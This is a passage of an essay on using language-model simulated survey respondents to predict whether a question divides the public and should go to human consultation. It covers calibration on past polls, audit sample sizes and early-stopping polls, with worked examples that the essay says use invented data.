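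The difficulty of a new question is unknown, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model on past surveys to predict it from the question's wording. Predicted and actual difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.48 in the election survey and 0.73 in a survey on behavioural economics. Difficulty can't exceed the variance of people's answers, so a question people agree on is always easy. Predicting difficulty may therefore partly amount to predicting division, which is encouraging for using models to gauge it.

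### Learning from past polls

All of these corrections use human answers to the question being asked, which are usually unavailable. An operator can instead calibrate the gauge on past polls, converting each simulated score into a probability that people are divided. The table below uses invented data for 400 past questions, half of which divide people.

| Simulated minority share | Settled questions | Contested questions | Share contested |
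|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 to 10% | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Above 10% | 30 | 120 | 80% |

According to the table, a new question with a simulated minority share of 1 percent has a 20 percent chance of being contested. If the cost-based threshold is 10 percent, the system should escalate the question, even though the simulated public is almost unanimous.

But pollsters tend to ask about things that divide people, so the table may not match everyday use. If only 100 of 1,000 everyday questions are contested and the gauge works as it did on the old polls, 10 contested and 360 settled questions will score below 2 percent. A question with such a score then has a 10/370 chance of being contested, or about 3 percent, so the system should answer it.

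The chance can rise again on new topics. If half of the contested questions score below 2 percent because the model fails to detect the disputes, the chance is 50/410, or about 12 percent, and the system should escalate again. It isn't possible to tell from the old polls which figure applies.

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use past questions to decide how many simulated answers to rely on, because too many make a biased estimate look precise. If 40 percent of people agree with something and 60 percent of simulated people do, a small simulated sample gives a range wide enough to include 40 percent, while a large one gives a narrow range around 60 percent that excludes it. The researchers find the largest number of simulated answers for which the range still includes the human result on most past questions.

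By one estimate, GPT-4o's answers to 385 questions from Pew's surveys were about as informative as answers from 58 people. GPT-5 mini, a newer but smaller model, did no better. On school mathematics questions, no model's answers were much more informative than those of 20 students.

The figure of 58 overstates how useful the simulation is for gauging division. It corresponds to about 116 simulated answers. Even if all of those answers agree, the cautious formula that Huang and colleagues used gives a range for the average opinion that covers more than a third of the scale. A conventional 95 percent range from 58 real people would be narrower on any question. The method also relies on new questions resembling the old ones.

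Evidence on whether calibration carries over to other questions is mixed. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) describes an attempt to predict a language model's polling error from the question's text and the respondents' demographics. The researchers considered the approach promising, but for one way of querying the language model, predicting the average error every time was more accurate than using the fitted error models.

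Fine-tuning may generalise better. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two models on about 2.9 million human responses. On unseen experiments, the models' error was 26 and 30 percent lower than GPT-4o's. The paper also cites a method that reduced the amount of real data required by 53 to 69 percent. Even with a 69 percent reduction, an operator would still need 31 real answers for every 100 required without the method.

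### Auditing questions scored as settled

The operator can also check the gauge on questions that come up in use. Nobody reviews a disputed question that the gauge has scored as settled, so the operator has to look for these errors, for example by asking people a random sample of the questions scored as settled.

If a fraction m of such questions are contested, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when m is about 1 percent. An audit of 300 questions that finds none contested therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate of missed disputes. The bound rises to about 1.6 percent if the audit finds one contested question, and to about 2.6 percent if it finds three.

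Asking 100 people about each of the 300 questions takes 30,000 answers. If each person answers 30 questions, the survey needs 1,000 people, the size of an ordinary national poll. The operator can spread it over several months, because nobody is waiting for the result.

Even with a bound of 1 percent, a system that settles 100,000 questions a month could miss 1,000 disputes. The human polls can also miss disputes, especially near the threshold. If they detect only three quarters of the contested questions, the bound rises from 1 to about 1.3 percent.

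A model can also perform poorly on new topics even when its overall result is good. If 2 percent of the questions scored as settled concern new topics and a third of those are really contested, they add only 0.7 points to the overall error rate. A random audit of 300 questions would include about six on new topics, so the operator should audit new topics separately. If none of 30 such questions turned out to be contested, the upper bound on the error rate for new topics would be about 10 percent.

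Audits have an advantage over old polls for calibration because the questions come from actual use and the human answers are newer than the model. But each result applies to only one version of the gauge, so the operator has to start the audits over after changing the model or prompt.

### Should a low score ever be enough?

An operator could escalate a question when its score is high, but not let the system settle a question on a low score alone. This rule makes sense if simulated publics usually disagree less than real ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are contested, and the gauge flags 40 of these and 18 of the 900 settled ones. A flagged question then has a 69 percent chance of being contested, up from 10 percent before the poll. An unflagged one still has a 6 percent chance, so a low score is only weak evidence that a question is settled.

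The rule also limits manipulation, because no one can now avoid a consultation by wording the question so that the simulated public agrees. A wording that produces disagreement can still cause a needless review, but real people then decide the question.

The main objection is that the rule saves few human answers. The system still needs another reason to settle each of the 942 unflagged questions. That reason could be a recent human poll or an explicit decision by someone responsible for the policy, but many questions will have neither. Asking 100 people about each of the 942 would take 94,200 answers, only 6 percent fewer than asking about all 1,000.

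Stopping early saves much more. The operator could ask 25 people first, treat the question as settled if no more than two dissent, and otherwise ask 75 more. If 30 percent of the public actually dissents, the first step would wrongly treat the question as settled less than 1 percent of the time. The operator would need only about 35 answers on average for a question on which 5 percent dissent.

If the contested questions have minorities of 30 percent and the settled ones 5 percent, checking the 942 unflagged questions this way takes about 36,000 answers. But an operator who skipped the simulated poll and used the same procedure on all 1,000 questions would need only about 41,000.
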